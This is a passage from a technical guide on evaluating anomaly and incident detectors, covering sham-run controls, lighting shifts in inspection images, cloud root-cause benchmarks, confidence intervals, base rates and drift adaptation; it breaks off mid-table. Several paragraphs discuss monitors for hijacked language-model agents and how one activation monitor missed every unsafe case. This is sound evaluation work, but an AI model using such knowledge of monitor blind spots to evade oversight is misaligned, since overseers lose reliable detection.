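The first control is a sham run, in which the tester carries out the whole injection procedure without the fault. The restart, warm-up, traffic and timing stay the same, and the injection tool starts on schedule with its strength set to zero. The detector should raise no alert. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, includes a simpler version, with healthy runs that used the same application, traffic and monitoring as the faulty ones but without the defect in the payment service.

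Suppose a detector raises an alert in 46 of 50 runs with an injected fault and in 20 of 50 sham runs, which follow the same procedure without the fault. The apparent recall is 92%, but the procedure alone causes an alert 40% of the time. The fault therefore triggered an alert that would not otherwise have occurred in at least 52% of runs (92 − 40) and at most 60% (the runs in which the procedure alone would have caused no alert).

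A sham run can't expose a trace that appears only when the fault is active. For example, if the process that causes an overload always uses the processor in the same rhythm, that rhythm won't appear in the sham runs. Causing the same fault with a second tool helps reveal the problem, because a detector that learned the first tool's rhythm will miss the fault when the second tool causes it.

For the second control, the tester trains a separate classifier to tell injected incidents from real ones and looks at which features it uses. The tester should compare incidents of the same kind, such as injected and real disk failures, because otherwise the classifier may only learn to tell disk failures from network failures. All events from one incident should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

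An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier found no useful difference between injected and real incidents, though with only a few real incidents it may have had too little data to find one. If the AUC is high, the tester has to judge how much each feature the classifier uses matters. Real disk failures may last longer than injected ones, which matters little if the detector ignores duration. A process name that occurs only in injected failures is a more serious problem, and the tester should remove it and measure recall again.

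The tester can also train a classifier to tell normal events in the test system from normal events in production. This shows where the test system is unrealistic without requiring real incidents, which are much harder to collect than normal events.

### Changing the light on a production line

In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (October 2026), Efe and Temizel combined two of the four methods. They altered the conditions in test photographs of five products and trained one of the detectors on synthetic anomalies. The test anomalies were real and consisted of missing, extra or wrongly combined parts.

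The researchers randomly left each test photograph unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15% within its frame. None of these changes affects whether a product has the right parts. The researchers then calculated one AUC over the whole mixture and averaged it over 100 random assignments.

Four of the detectors score a photograph at least partly by comparing it with normal ones. The researchers' own detector is a classifier trained to tell normal photographs from edited ones. To make the edited ones, the researchers had a language model propose ways to break the rules for each product, such as putting two pins in a compartment meant for one, and an image editor apply them to normal photographs. People checked the results before training. The table gives AUC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

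| Detector | Unaltered photographs | Average of the six altered conditions, each tested alone | All conditions mixed | Loss of ranking | Movement of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 22.7 | 6.9 |
| SALAD | 96.4 | 85.6 | 62.3 | 10.8 | 23.3 |
| LogSAD | 89.2 | 77.5 | 73.9 | 11.7 | 3.6 |
| PatchCore | 75.4 | 68.3 | 65.7 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Classifier | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
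| Classifier trained without brightness or zoom changes | 93.2 | 92.8 | 92.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The four detectors that compare images with normal photographs lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points. PatchCore lost the fewest, but it started only 25.4 points above chance and lost 38% of that margin.

The last two columns divide each loss into two parts. To see how they differ, suppose that good products score 1 and defective ones 3 in bright light, while in dim light they score 5 and 7. The AUC within each condition is 100%. But if half the photographs of each kind are dim, good products in dim light score higher than defective ones in bright light. One in four pairs of a good and a defective product is then in the wrong order, and the overall AUC falls to 75%. A separate threshold for each lighting condition would fix this. If dim light instead made good and defective products score alike, no threshold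 could separate them.

Most of SALAD's loss comes from scores shifting with the light, so a factory could recover much of it by measuring the light and adjusting the threshold to match. CSAD mainly became worse at ranking anomalous images above normal ones, and its AUC would stay at 75% even with a separate threshold for every condition. This split between the two causes is slightly inexact because the mixture includes unaltered photographs and the average of separate conditions does not. If the average included them, shifting scores would account for about 10 of the 29.6 points CSAD lost, instead of 7.

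The classifier's small drop, from 94.9% to 94.1%, is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because its training included the same ranges of brightness and zoom as the test. The version trained without those ranges also lost less than a percentage point, which is better evidence. But the study doesn't show that synthetic anomalies caused this stability. CSAD and SALAD also used synthetic anomalies in training, and the classifier differs from them in several other ways. Efe and Temizel suggest that weighing evidence for the normal and anomalous classes against each other helps, and acknowledge that training with blur and noise may have contributed.

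Comparison with normal images can also be made less fragile. In *NFAD*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) altered the lighting and background of normal photographs to find which of a network's features responded, then removed those responses before comparing images. On photographs of engine blades with real changes of background, lighting and viewpoint, their detector had an average AUC of 91.0%, compared with 86.7% without this step and 68.5% for PatchCore. It did worst, at 86.0%, when the viewpoint changed, which was the only change they had not imitated.

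Efe and Temizel tested only two artificial changes on one collection of photographs. Real dim light also adds noise and falls unevenly, and products may shift under the camera. The study did not separately test real defects of types missing from the generated list. On unaltered photographs, CSAD and SALAD were 2.8 and 1.5 points better than the classifier, so either may be preferable where a factory can keep its lighting constant.

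### Simple rules on cloud benchmarks

Before making their own benchmark, Fang and colleagues tested whether existing ones were hard enough to distinguish sophisticated methods from simple ones. The task was to name the service that caused a failure. Their simple method raises an alert when a measurement exceeds its usual range, when responses take several times longer than normal, or when words such as "ERROR" become frequent in the logs. It then names the service with the most alerts.

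On one version of Train-Ticket, this method identified the right service in 93% of cases, compared with 87% for a published method called Nezha. On an e-commerce dataset it reached 63%, compared with 72% for a neural network called ART. It trailed the published methods by more than 10 percentage points on only one benchmark, where the training and test failures closely resembled each other. The figures for the published methods came from their original papers, so the conditions may have differed somewhat.

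The injected faults explain much of this result. In 68% of 737 cases, only the service with the fault showed pronounced symptoms. In another 18%, no service did. Only the remaining 14% had stronger symptoms in another service and so required a method to trace how the failure had spread.

Fang and colleagues' own benchmark contains the 1,430 injections that affected users. The simple method was 28% accurate on this benchmark, and only four of the eleven published methods did better, the best with 37%. The simple method's first five guesses included the right service in 80% of cases, more often than any other method's did.

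Learned models sometimes outperform statistical rules. In *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a learned causal model ranked the right service first in 88% and 78% of cases on two benchmarks, compared with 75% and 70% for a rule based on standard deviations. Their accuracy was almost equal when the top three guesses counted.

A method may also do well only because of what a benchmark happens to record. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) tested a published method, BARO, on two collections of injected faults from the same online shop. Its accuracy was 85% on the first and 7% on the second, which also recorded disk activity. BARO ranked the database's disk activity as the most likely cause in 81 of the 90 cases there, whatever the fault.

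The new benchmark also has a drawback for testing incident detectors, because Fang and colleagues kept an injection only if their checks found a drop in successful requests or a rise in response times. A detector that applied the same checks would catch every incident in the benchmark, which contains none of the subtler faults that those checks missed. Testers should therefore keep all the injections and record separately whether each fault took effect and whether it affected users.

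### Choosing what to inject

Many tests use only a few kinds of fault. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) tests its detector on three datasets, each with three kinds of fault. If every memory fault slows responses and every test runs under heavy load, high recall doesn't show whether the detector relies on the fault, the slow responses or the load. Testers should therefore vary the cause, the symptom and the context separately. Each row of the table after the first changes one of them.

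| Cause | Symptom | Context | Should it raise an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Slow responses | Busy weekday | Yes |
| Faulty network link | Slow responses | Busy weekday | Yes |
| Memory leak | A service stops writing logs | Busy weekday | Yes |
| Memory leak | Slow responses | Quiet night | Yes |
| No fault, but a sales campaign | Slow responses | Busy weekday | No |

Testers can often change the symptom by changing the strength of the fault. For example, a slow leak delays responses, while a fast one may stop the service. The third row matters because some methods assume that faults produce more events. Fang and colleagues found that Nezha could treat a stopped service's lack of events as normal operation. A detector that raises an alert in the last row may have learned to recognise slow responses rather than faults.

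Changing one thing at a time will miss failures that need a particular combination, so testers should add some random combinations. Four causes, three symptoms and five contexts give 60 combinations, although some will be impossible to produce. Testers should also randomize start times and mix sham runs in with the real ones.

People who did not build the detector should design some of the incidents. Builders tend to inject the faults they had in mind when they chose the features, which are the faults the detector is most likely to catch. The outside designers need a description of the system and its past incidents, but they should not see the detector's features or threshold, and the builders should not see the new incidents until the detector is final. Lincoln Laboratory separated these roles in 1999, when it launched the attacks and other groups supplied the detectors. A detector could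 still recognize the attacks by their time-to-live values, so incidents designed by outsiders need the same two controls.

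## How many incidents a claim of generalisation needs

Testing a detector on held-out, later or injected incidents produces counts, such as 27 of 30 outages caught. To make a claim about future incidents from these counts, the builder has to account for how rare incidents are in deployment and how little a small test can rule out.

### Precision when incidents are rare

Suppose a detector processes a million events a day, 10 of them incidents, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It catches 9 incidents and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is 9 out of 1,009, or 0.9%. In general, if incidents make up a share π of events, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate,

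precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Perfect recall would raise the precision in this example to only 1.0%. For half of all alerts to be incidents, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or 9 false alarms a day. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most learned intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions reaching 0.1%.

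Test sets usually contain a much larger share of incidents than real streams. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for language-model agents, most of them meant to catch agents that an attacker has redirected. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiments, a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.88 caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. In their test set, where half the sessions were attacks, these rates give a precision of 80%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, the same rates would give a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

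Precision also depends on which normal events the test contains. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives.

The false positive rate should be measured per unit that operators review, such as a task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a task with ten steps, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the steps are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks will have at least one alarm. A rate of 5% per step could therefore be far too high for a team that has to investigate every task with an alarm.

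### When the detector misses nothing

Suppose a detector catches all 30 incidents in a test. If its true miss rate were u, it would do so with probability (1 − u)^30. The 95% upper limit is the value of u that makes this probability 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small clinical studies in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. A common approximation, the rule of three, is 3/n, which gives 10% here. The formula also shows how many incidents a test needs before it starts:

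| Miss rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Incidents needed if the detector misses none | Incidents needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The team has to fix the number of incidents in advance. If it plans to test 59, sees the detector miss one and then adds 34 more to reach 93, it has given itself two chances to pass, and its confidence is below 95%.

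The same calculation applies to false alarms. Gao needed 59 independent harmless cases to certify a false positive rate of at most 5%. One benchmark had only 23, too few even for a limit of 10%, so Gao set no threshold there and did not count having no false alarms as a success. Certifying a rate of at most 0.1% takes at least 2,995 independent normal events.

These limits assume that the test incidents are drawn independently from the same distribution as the future incidents the claim covers, and that someone would have noticed any miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a test that counts only labelled incidents.

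If the detector misses some incidents, the builder needs an interval for recall. The textbook formula, r ± 1.96 √(r(1 − r)/n), works badly when n is small and recall r is high, and if the detector misses nothing the interval has no width at all. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier with a true recall of 95% and 20 positive cases. The textbook 95% interval contained the true recall only 66% of the time. The Wilson interval is much more reliable. With z = 1.96, it is

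[ nr + z²/2 ± z √(nr(1 − r) + z²/4) ] / (n + z²).

The Wilson interval has a similar effect to adding two hits and two misses to the data. For a recall of 88% on 30 incidents, it runs from 72% to 96%, while the textbook formula gives 76% to nearly 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found the Wilson interval to be among the best for small yes-or-no evaluations.

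In these formulas, n is the number of incidents in the test set, not the total number of events. Anglin calculates that measuring a recall of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 145 incidents. If 1% of events are incidents, a random sample would need about 14,500 labelled events to include that many.

### When the claim concerns new kinds

Suppose the 30 incidents came from only 5 kinds, each held out of training in turn. Thirty catches then say a lot about those kinds, but a claim about novel incidents concerns kinds that nobody has seen yet, and for this claim the test has a sample of 5. The builder first has to define what it means to miss a kind, for example catching fewer than half of its incidents. If the detector missed none of the 5, the 95% upper limit on the share of kinds it would miss is

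1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 45%.

With no misses on any of the six attack families in Zaro's experiment, this limit would still have been 39%. With no misses on Fomin's 17 groups of prompts, it would have been 16%. Lowering it to 10% takes 29 kinds of incident with no misses, and few archives contain that many.

The calculated limit also depends on how finely analysts divide incidents. Splitting the 5 kinds into 15 subtypes would lower the calculated limit to 18% without any new data, but that figure is valid only if the subtypes are independent draws. Subtypes that share a cause are not independent, because the detector will tend to catch or miss them together.

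The more serious problem is that the recorded kinds of incident are not a random sample of future kinds. They include only kinds that somebody noticed, and attackers adapt to detectors. The 45% limit accounts only for the small number of recorded kinds, so it is too optimistic if future kinds are harder to detect.

### Effective sample size

Incidents in the same group, such as one kind or one attack campaign, tend to be caught or missed together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this tendency as the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups. With n incidents in groups of m, the effective sample size is

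n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 200 incidents in groups of 20 with a within-group correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200 / 10.5, or about 19 incidents. It would be 200 if ρ were 0 and 10, the number of groups, if ρ were 1.

Suppose recall on the 200 incidents is 90%. A Wilson interval that treats them as independent runs from 85% to 93%, while one that uses the effective sample size runs from 69% to 97%. Anglin recommends also correcting for the small number of groups by multiplying the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. For 10 groups, the interval becomes 65% to 98%.

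In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true value only about 65% of the time, while the corrected ones came close to 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) had earlier found that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage, but Anglin's results suggest that the simpler correction is often good enough. The correction's main weakness is that the builder has to estimate ρ, which is difficult with few groups and impossible if the detector caught everything. Counting groups is safer in that case.

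Grouping also affects which incidents are worth collecting. With 400 cases, a recall of 90% and ρ = 0.1, Anglin's interval extends 4.3 percentage points either side if the cases come in groups of 10, and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50. Ten more incidents of a new kind are therefore more useful than ten more of a familiar kind. Variations generated from an existing incident are likewise less useful than incidents of a new kind. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests language-model agents with 600 requests derived from 60 originals, and corrects its standard errors because variations of the same original are not independent.

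### Why AUC can hide a failure

AUC covers every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but operators who can accept at most 0.1% care only about the first thousandth of that range. The table compares three detectors. The first is the earlier example, in which scores follow N(0, 1) for normal events and N(2, 1) for incidents. The other two separate some incidents perfectly from normal events and score the rest like normal events.

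| Detector | AUC | Recall at a false positive rate of 5% | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian scores | 0.92 | 64% | 14% |
| Separates 84% of incidents | 0.92 | 85% | 84% |
| Separates 70% of incidents | 0.85 | 72% | 70% |

At a rate of 0.1%, the detector with the lowest AUC catches five times as many incidents as the first one.

Gao tested a monitor that reads the activations of a language-model agent. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task, and an attempt was unsafe if the agent carried out an attacker's instructions. The monitor's AUC on single attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. If the cases are independent, the upper limit on its recall is 7.6%. Part of the gap arises because the AUC is computed on single attempts, while any one of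 several safe attempts can cause a false alarm in a case, so the threshold has to be higher. Gao had planned for at least 40 cases with an unsafe attempt and therefore labels the test as having too little data.

F1 is not a good substitute for AUC. *REALIS* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images, and the detector with the second-highest F1 on the hardest images flagged 59% of real photographs as AI-generated.

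Reporting recall at false positive rates that operators could accept is more useful. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) does this for classifiers that look for malicious logic gates in chip designs. XGBoost caught 55.6% of the malicious gates at a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, and 69.4% at 0.5%. The test set had 11,392 gates, of which about 72 were malicious, so the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 44% to 66%. Gates in the same malicious circuit are probably not independent, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

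### Thresholds chosen on the test set

A threshold chosen to give the best result on the test data fits the chance features of that sample. If the lowest-scoring incidents in the sample happen to score a little higher than usual, a threshold just below them will catch every incident in the sample but miss some later ones.

In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect for a questionnaire that sums patients' answers into a score. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated these participants as the whole population. For each sample size, they drew 1,000 random samples from this population and chose the threshold in each sample that maximised recall minus the false positive rate.

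| Participants in each sample | Average overstatement of recall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

The best threshold for the population was 8, but the chosen threshold ranged from 2 to 21 in samples of 100 participants. When Levis and colleagues fixed the threshold at 8 in advance, the average error in recall was less than 1 point at every sample size. A learned detector may behave somewhat differently, but the same bias is a reason to set its threshold on separate data, as the earlier test procedures do.

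### Comparing detectors on the same incidents

Two detectors tested on the same incidents often miss the same ones, and comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores this overlap. Suppose detector A catches 80 of 100 incidents and detector B catches 72 at the same false positive rate.

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 70 | 10 |
| A misses | 2 | 18 |

Detectors A and B disagree on only 12 incidents, and A catches 10 of them. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A paired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 points. Treating the results as two independent samples gives a difference of 8 points, plus or minus 12, which would make it seem that B could easily be the better detector.

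Abbasi and colleagues computed paired intervals by resampling the same sessions for both detectors. A released monitor had an AUC of 0.856 (0.837 to 0.874), and their logistic regression had an AUC of 0.879 (0.862 to 0.895). The interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.043, excludes zero even though the two detectors' intervals overlap.

Ye and colleagues prove that the number of test events sufficient to compare two detectors' recall grows with the inverse square of the share of those events that are incidents. By this bound, a test set with 1% incidents would need a hundred times as many events as one with 10%. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and tenfold is a better rule of thumb because the comparison depends mainly on the number of incidents.

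Trying many detectors on one small test set exaggerates the best result, as reusing a held-out group does. It also invalidates the upper limit on the miss rate calculated for a detector that missed nothing. Suppose a team tests 20 detectors on 30 incidents, and each detector has a true miss rate of 10%. Each has a 4% chance of catching all 30. If their errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one catches all 30, and the team may then claim that its miss rate is below 9.5%.

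The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% error probability by the number of detectors. The limit for a detector that misses nothing then becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/30), or 18%, and the team needs 60 incidents instead of 30 to bring it back to 9.5%. Abbasi and colleagues used the less strict Holm correction. With k comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/k, the next at most 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A team can avoid the correction by choosing a detector on one set of incidents and testing only that detector on another.

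### A model statement of results

A statement of results should let readers work out which future incidents it covers and what would make it wrong. Here is an invented example for an outage detector.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Future incidents | Severe outages in our two existing data centres over the next six months, of kinds absent from the training data |
| Unit of sampling | The kind. We tested 120 outages of 12 kinds, 10 of each, and held out each kind in turn. With ρ = 0.27, the effective sample size is about 35 |
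| Alert budget | 20 false alerts a day, at a threshold we set beforehand on other normal events. If two such outages occur each week, about 1% of alerts will be correct |
| Recall | 70% (95% interval 51% to 84%) |
| Worst kind | Faulty network links, with 1 of 10 outages caught. Recall was below half for 3 of the 12 kinds, and the 95% upper limit on the share of such kinds is 53% |
| Choice of detector | We compared five candidates on other outages and tested only the winner on these |
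| Assumptions | New kinds are no harder to detect than these 12, our records include the outages that matter, and the log format and normal workload stay as they were in the test |

The interval for recall uses Anglin's correction for 12 groups. The worst of the 12 kinds will tend to look slightly worse than it is, for the same reason that the best of 20 detectors looks better than it is. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend giving the false positive rate for each type of normal event, which here might mean separate rates for routine backups and ordinary traffic.

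A team with only five kinds of outage could fill in the same table, but its upper limit on the share of kinds missed would be at least 45%. It would do better to claim recall only on new outages of those five kinds, and to report its results on held-out kinds as five separate cases.

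## Noticing and handling shift after deployment

After deployment, a detector's operator can see the features, scores and number of alerts immediately, while labels arrive late or never. The unlabelled data can reveal that something has changed, but they do not determine recall, because the same data can be consistent with different sets of actual incidents.

A hypothetical detector flags every disk with slow reads. In 10,000 past events, it flagged 70 of the 100 disk failures and 495 of the 9,900 normal events. Later it flags 1,130 of 10,000 events, twice as many as before. The table shows four explanations that would all produce exactly the same stream of flags.

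| What changed | Failures | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reads became more common, and the risk of failure at a given read speed stayed the same | 168 | 83% | 12% |
| Failures became more common | 969 | 70% | 60% |
| Slow reads became more common among healthy disks | 100 | 70% | 6% |
| The same, and another 100 disks with normal read speeds are failing in a novel way | 200 | 35% | 6% |

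Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the problem is general. Even with complete knowledge of the old labelled data and the new features, nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without assumptions that leave only one possible P(y | x) for that data. The first row of the table assumes covariate shift and the second assumes prior probability shift, which Garg and colleagues call label shift, and these assumptions give definite but different answers.

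The same paper proposes a practical way to estimate error, called average thresholded confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of validation events. The operator finds the confidence level that 4% of those events fall below. If 9% of later events fall below it, the estimated error rate is 9%. In tests on image and language benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. It assumes that the same confidence level still matches the error rate after the shift, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this must fail for some shifts. The estimate is also a poor guide to recall, because it counts a missed incident as a correct answer if the detector was confident that the event was normal. If incidents make up 1% of events, a detector that misses them all can still be 99% accurate.

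### When resetting the threshold helps

Suppose a detector's scores follow N(0, 1) for normal events and N(4, 1) for incidents. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 95%. Then a software update raises the average score of normal events by 0.5. The threshold is now 1.83 standard deviations above that average, so the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. With 10,000 normal events a day, false alarms rise from 100 to about 340 a day. Raising the threshold to 2.83 brings them back to 100.

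| What changes | False positive rate, old threshold | Recall, old threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 99% | 95% |
| Only normal scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 95% | 88% |
| A proxy fails, and incidents now score N(1, 1) | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Resetting the threshold fully repairs the detector only if incident scores moved along with normal ones. It doesn't help with the failed proxy, because normal scores have not changed and the threshold stays where it was. To restore 95% recall, the operator would have to lower the threshold to −0.67, which would flag 75% of normal events. The detector no longer separates incidents from normal events well, so it needs different features or new training data.

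Scores can also fall, as they did for the smoothed inspection photographs. If every score fell by 0.5, the false positive rate would drop to 0.2% and recall to 88%. Resetting the threshold would fix this too.

An operator without labels may reset the threshold so that it always flags the highest-scoring 1% of recent events. This assumes that any rise in alerts comes from normal events. If an attacker causes 300 of the day's 10,000 events, a threshold that flags only 100 can catch at most a third of the attacker's events.

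### How drift detectors work

Drift detectors compare new events with old ones and report when they differ. Transcend and its successor Transcendent, both developed for malware classifiers, check one event at a time:

1. For each class, measure how unlike the rest of the class each of a set of known events is.
2. Measure the same for a new event, using the class that the classifier assigned to it. The event's p-value is the share of known events in that class that are at least as unlike the rest.
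3. If the p-value is below a chosen limit, reject the classifier's decision and pass the event to an analyst.

If a program classified as benign is more unusual than 990 of 1,000 known benign programs, its p-value is about 0.01, and a limit of 0.05 would reject the classification. But malware that closely resembles benign programs gets a high p-value, so the check accepts its classification as benign.

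For models of normal events, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, compare whole distributions of scores instead. Their method, OWAD, has four steps:

1. Replace each score with the share of past normal events that look stranger. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of them do.
2. Draw a histogram of these values for old events and another for new ones, and measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the shares of events in each bar. Then shuffle the old and new events together many times, and count how often two random groups differ as much as the real ones. If they rarely do, report a shift.
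3. Choose as many old events and as few new ones as possible that together reproduce the new distribution. Analysts label only the chosen new events and discard any incidents among them.
4. Retrain the model on the chosen events, with a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to the old events that are still typical.

The penalty in the last step is λ Σ Ω_i (θ*_i − θ_i)², where θ_i and θ*_i are the old and new values of parameter i, Ω_i measures its importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

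In the example with a rise of 0.5, each tenth of the scale would hold 10% of normal events before the update. Afterwards, the tenth with the strangest events would hold 22% and the tenth with the most ordinary events 3.7%. A test on a few hundred events would easily detect this change. Converting the scores first matters in practice because raw scores often bunch together. On network traffic and system logs that had shifted, the test gave p-values of 0.13 and 0.06 with raw scores, and below 0.01 with converted ones.

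### What drift detection achieved

Han and colleagues compared several methods on 214 days of logs from a supercomputer. They updated the model once with each method, in the first of ten later periods, and each method could use labels for at most 30% of the new events set aside for updating. The table gives results for that first period and the F1 two periods later.

| Method | False alarms | Missed incidents | F1 | F1 two periods later |
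|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Retraining on old and new events | 2,238 | 233 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Transcendent, modified | 1,508 | 552 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Transcendent was at a disadvantage here because its designers meant it to reject doubtful decisions, not to choose events for retraining, and because the researchers had to leave out its usual threshold search, which requires labelled incidents. Its result is still a useful warning, because missed incidents quadrupled while F1 rose, and a team that approved updates by F1 alone would have released the update.

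The researchers also tried OWAD on security logs from a Chinese power grid over 18 weeks. The table shows the number of false alarms on three devices.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift found, so no update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service had changed sharply. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. An operator needed about half an hour to label and explain the roughly 200 log entries that OWAD had selected for one device.

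The grid test measured only false alarms, because nobody knew which incidents had occurred. An update that taught the model to accept almost anything would also have reduced false alarms. The recall of a model trained only on normal events falls if new incidents look more like normal events. Han and colleagues describe such models as immune to changes in abnormal behaviour because their training uses no incidents, but this is true only of the training.

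A drift detector can also miss a failed proxy because incidents are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 events are incidents, and their scores fall from N(4, 1) to N(1, 1). The number of events in the strangest tenth of the scale would then fall from about 1,090 to 1,029. Two samples from an unchanged stream would differ by that much about one time in six. Alerts would fall more noticeably, from about 194 to 108, but the operator could mistake this for a drop in incidents, as with the disk detector.

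### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

With enough events, a statistical test will also detect harmless changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, D3M, that is meant to avoid alarms about such changes by measuring disagreement between versions of a classifier. D3M learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the classifier's last layer, from which it can draw many slightly different sets of predictions.

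To establish the usual range, D3M takes many random samples of held-out data from before deployment and records, for each sample, the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with the average prediction. During use, it calculates the same rate for each batch of new events and raises an alarm if the rate is above, for example, 95% of the recorded ones. If nothing has changed, about 5% of batches will cause a false alarm.

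D3M needs neither new labels nor access to the training data during use, which helps hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every machine. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift and how labels relate to features. The sets of predictions are also computed using the same network layers, except for the last. If the earlier layers discard the signs of a novel incident, every set will probably label it normal.

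*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two other recent approaches. One trains a second model to estimate where the first makes errors. The other adjusts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm when a shift is extreme or changes the relation between features and labels.

### Adapting with pseudo-labels

After a shift is detected, new events still need labels before the detector can be retrained on them. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) replace analysts' labels with pseudo-labels, which the model generates. An autoencoder first learns from labelled traffic to place normal events close together and attacks far from them. The system then measures how similar each event is to the average normal event, and fits one Gaussian distribution to the similarities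 of normal events and another to those of attacks. It gives each new event the label whose distribution makes the event's similarity more probable.

The autoencoder's encoder and decoder can give different labels, so the system uses whichever separated the two distributions better in training. It then tests for a shift, selects a small set of old and new events, and trains a copy of the model on them while keeping the similarities between pairs of events close to those in the original model.

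F1 was up to 11.7% higher than OWAD's, even though OWAD used the threshold that worked best for it, and up to 7.4% higher than that of SSF, which stores representative past events and retrains on them. But there are reasons to doubt that the result would hold on a real network. In one experiment, the researchers trained on traffic from 2017 and tested on traffic from 2019. The 2019 data contained few normal events, so they generated more by interpolation, and 1,245,236 of the 1,270,155 normal events in the final dataset were synthetic. They seem to have done this before splitting the data into adaptation and test sets, in which case test events could be blends of events used for adaptation.

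The features also included network addresses, connection identifiers and timestamps. In staged recordings, these can reveal which machines attacked and when. Mousavipour and colleagues did not test whether their model relied on them.

### When adaptation teaches the detector to accept incidents

A model that adapts to unlabelled events may learn to treat incidents as normal. Suppose a memory leak raises a server's average reading by 0.3 standard deviations a week. The average passes a fixed detector's threshold of 2.33 standard deviations in week 8. A detector that re-centres itself every week on the previous week's readings never measures a rise of more than 0.3, so it flags only about 2% of the readings each week until the server fails.

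*When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tabular data meant to reduce this danger. An autoencoder first learns to reconstruct normal events, and its own internal representations of them, from partly masked input. During use, the method selects the new events that look most clearly normal or anomalous and ignores the rest. It trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the apparently normal events well and the apparent anomalies badly. It also pulls the apparently normal events towards their three nearest known normal neighbours and pushes the apparent anomalies away. It repeats these steps while enough clear cases remain.

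The researchers tested the method on 15 datasets and removed parts of it to see which mattered. The last column gives results for a thyroid disease dataset.

| Version | Average AUC | AUC, thyroid |
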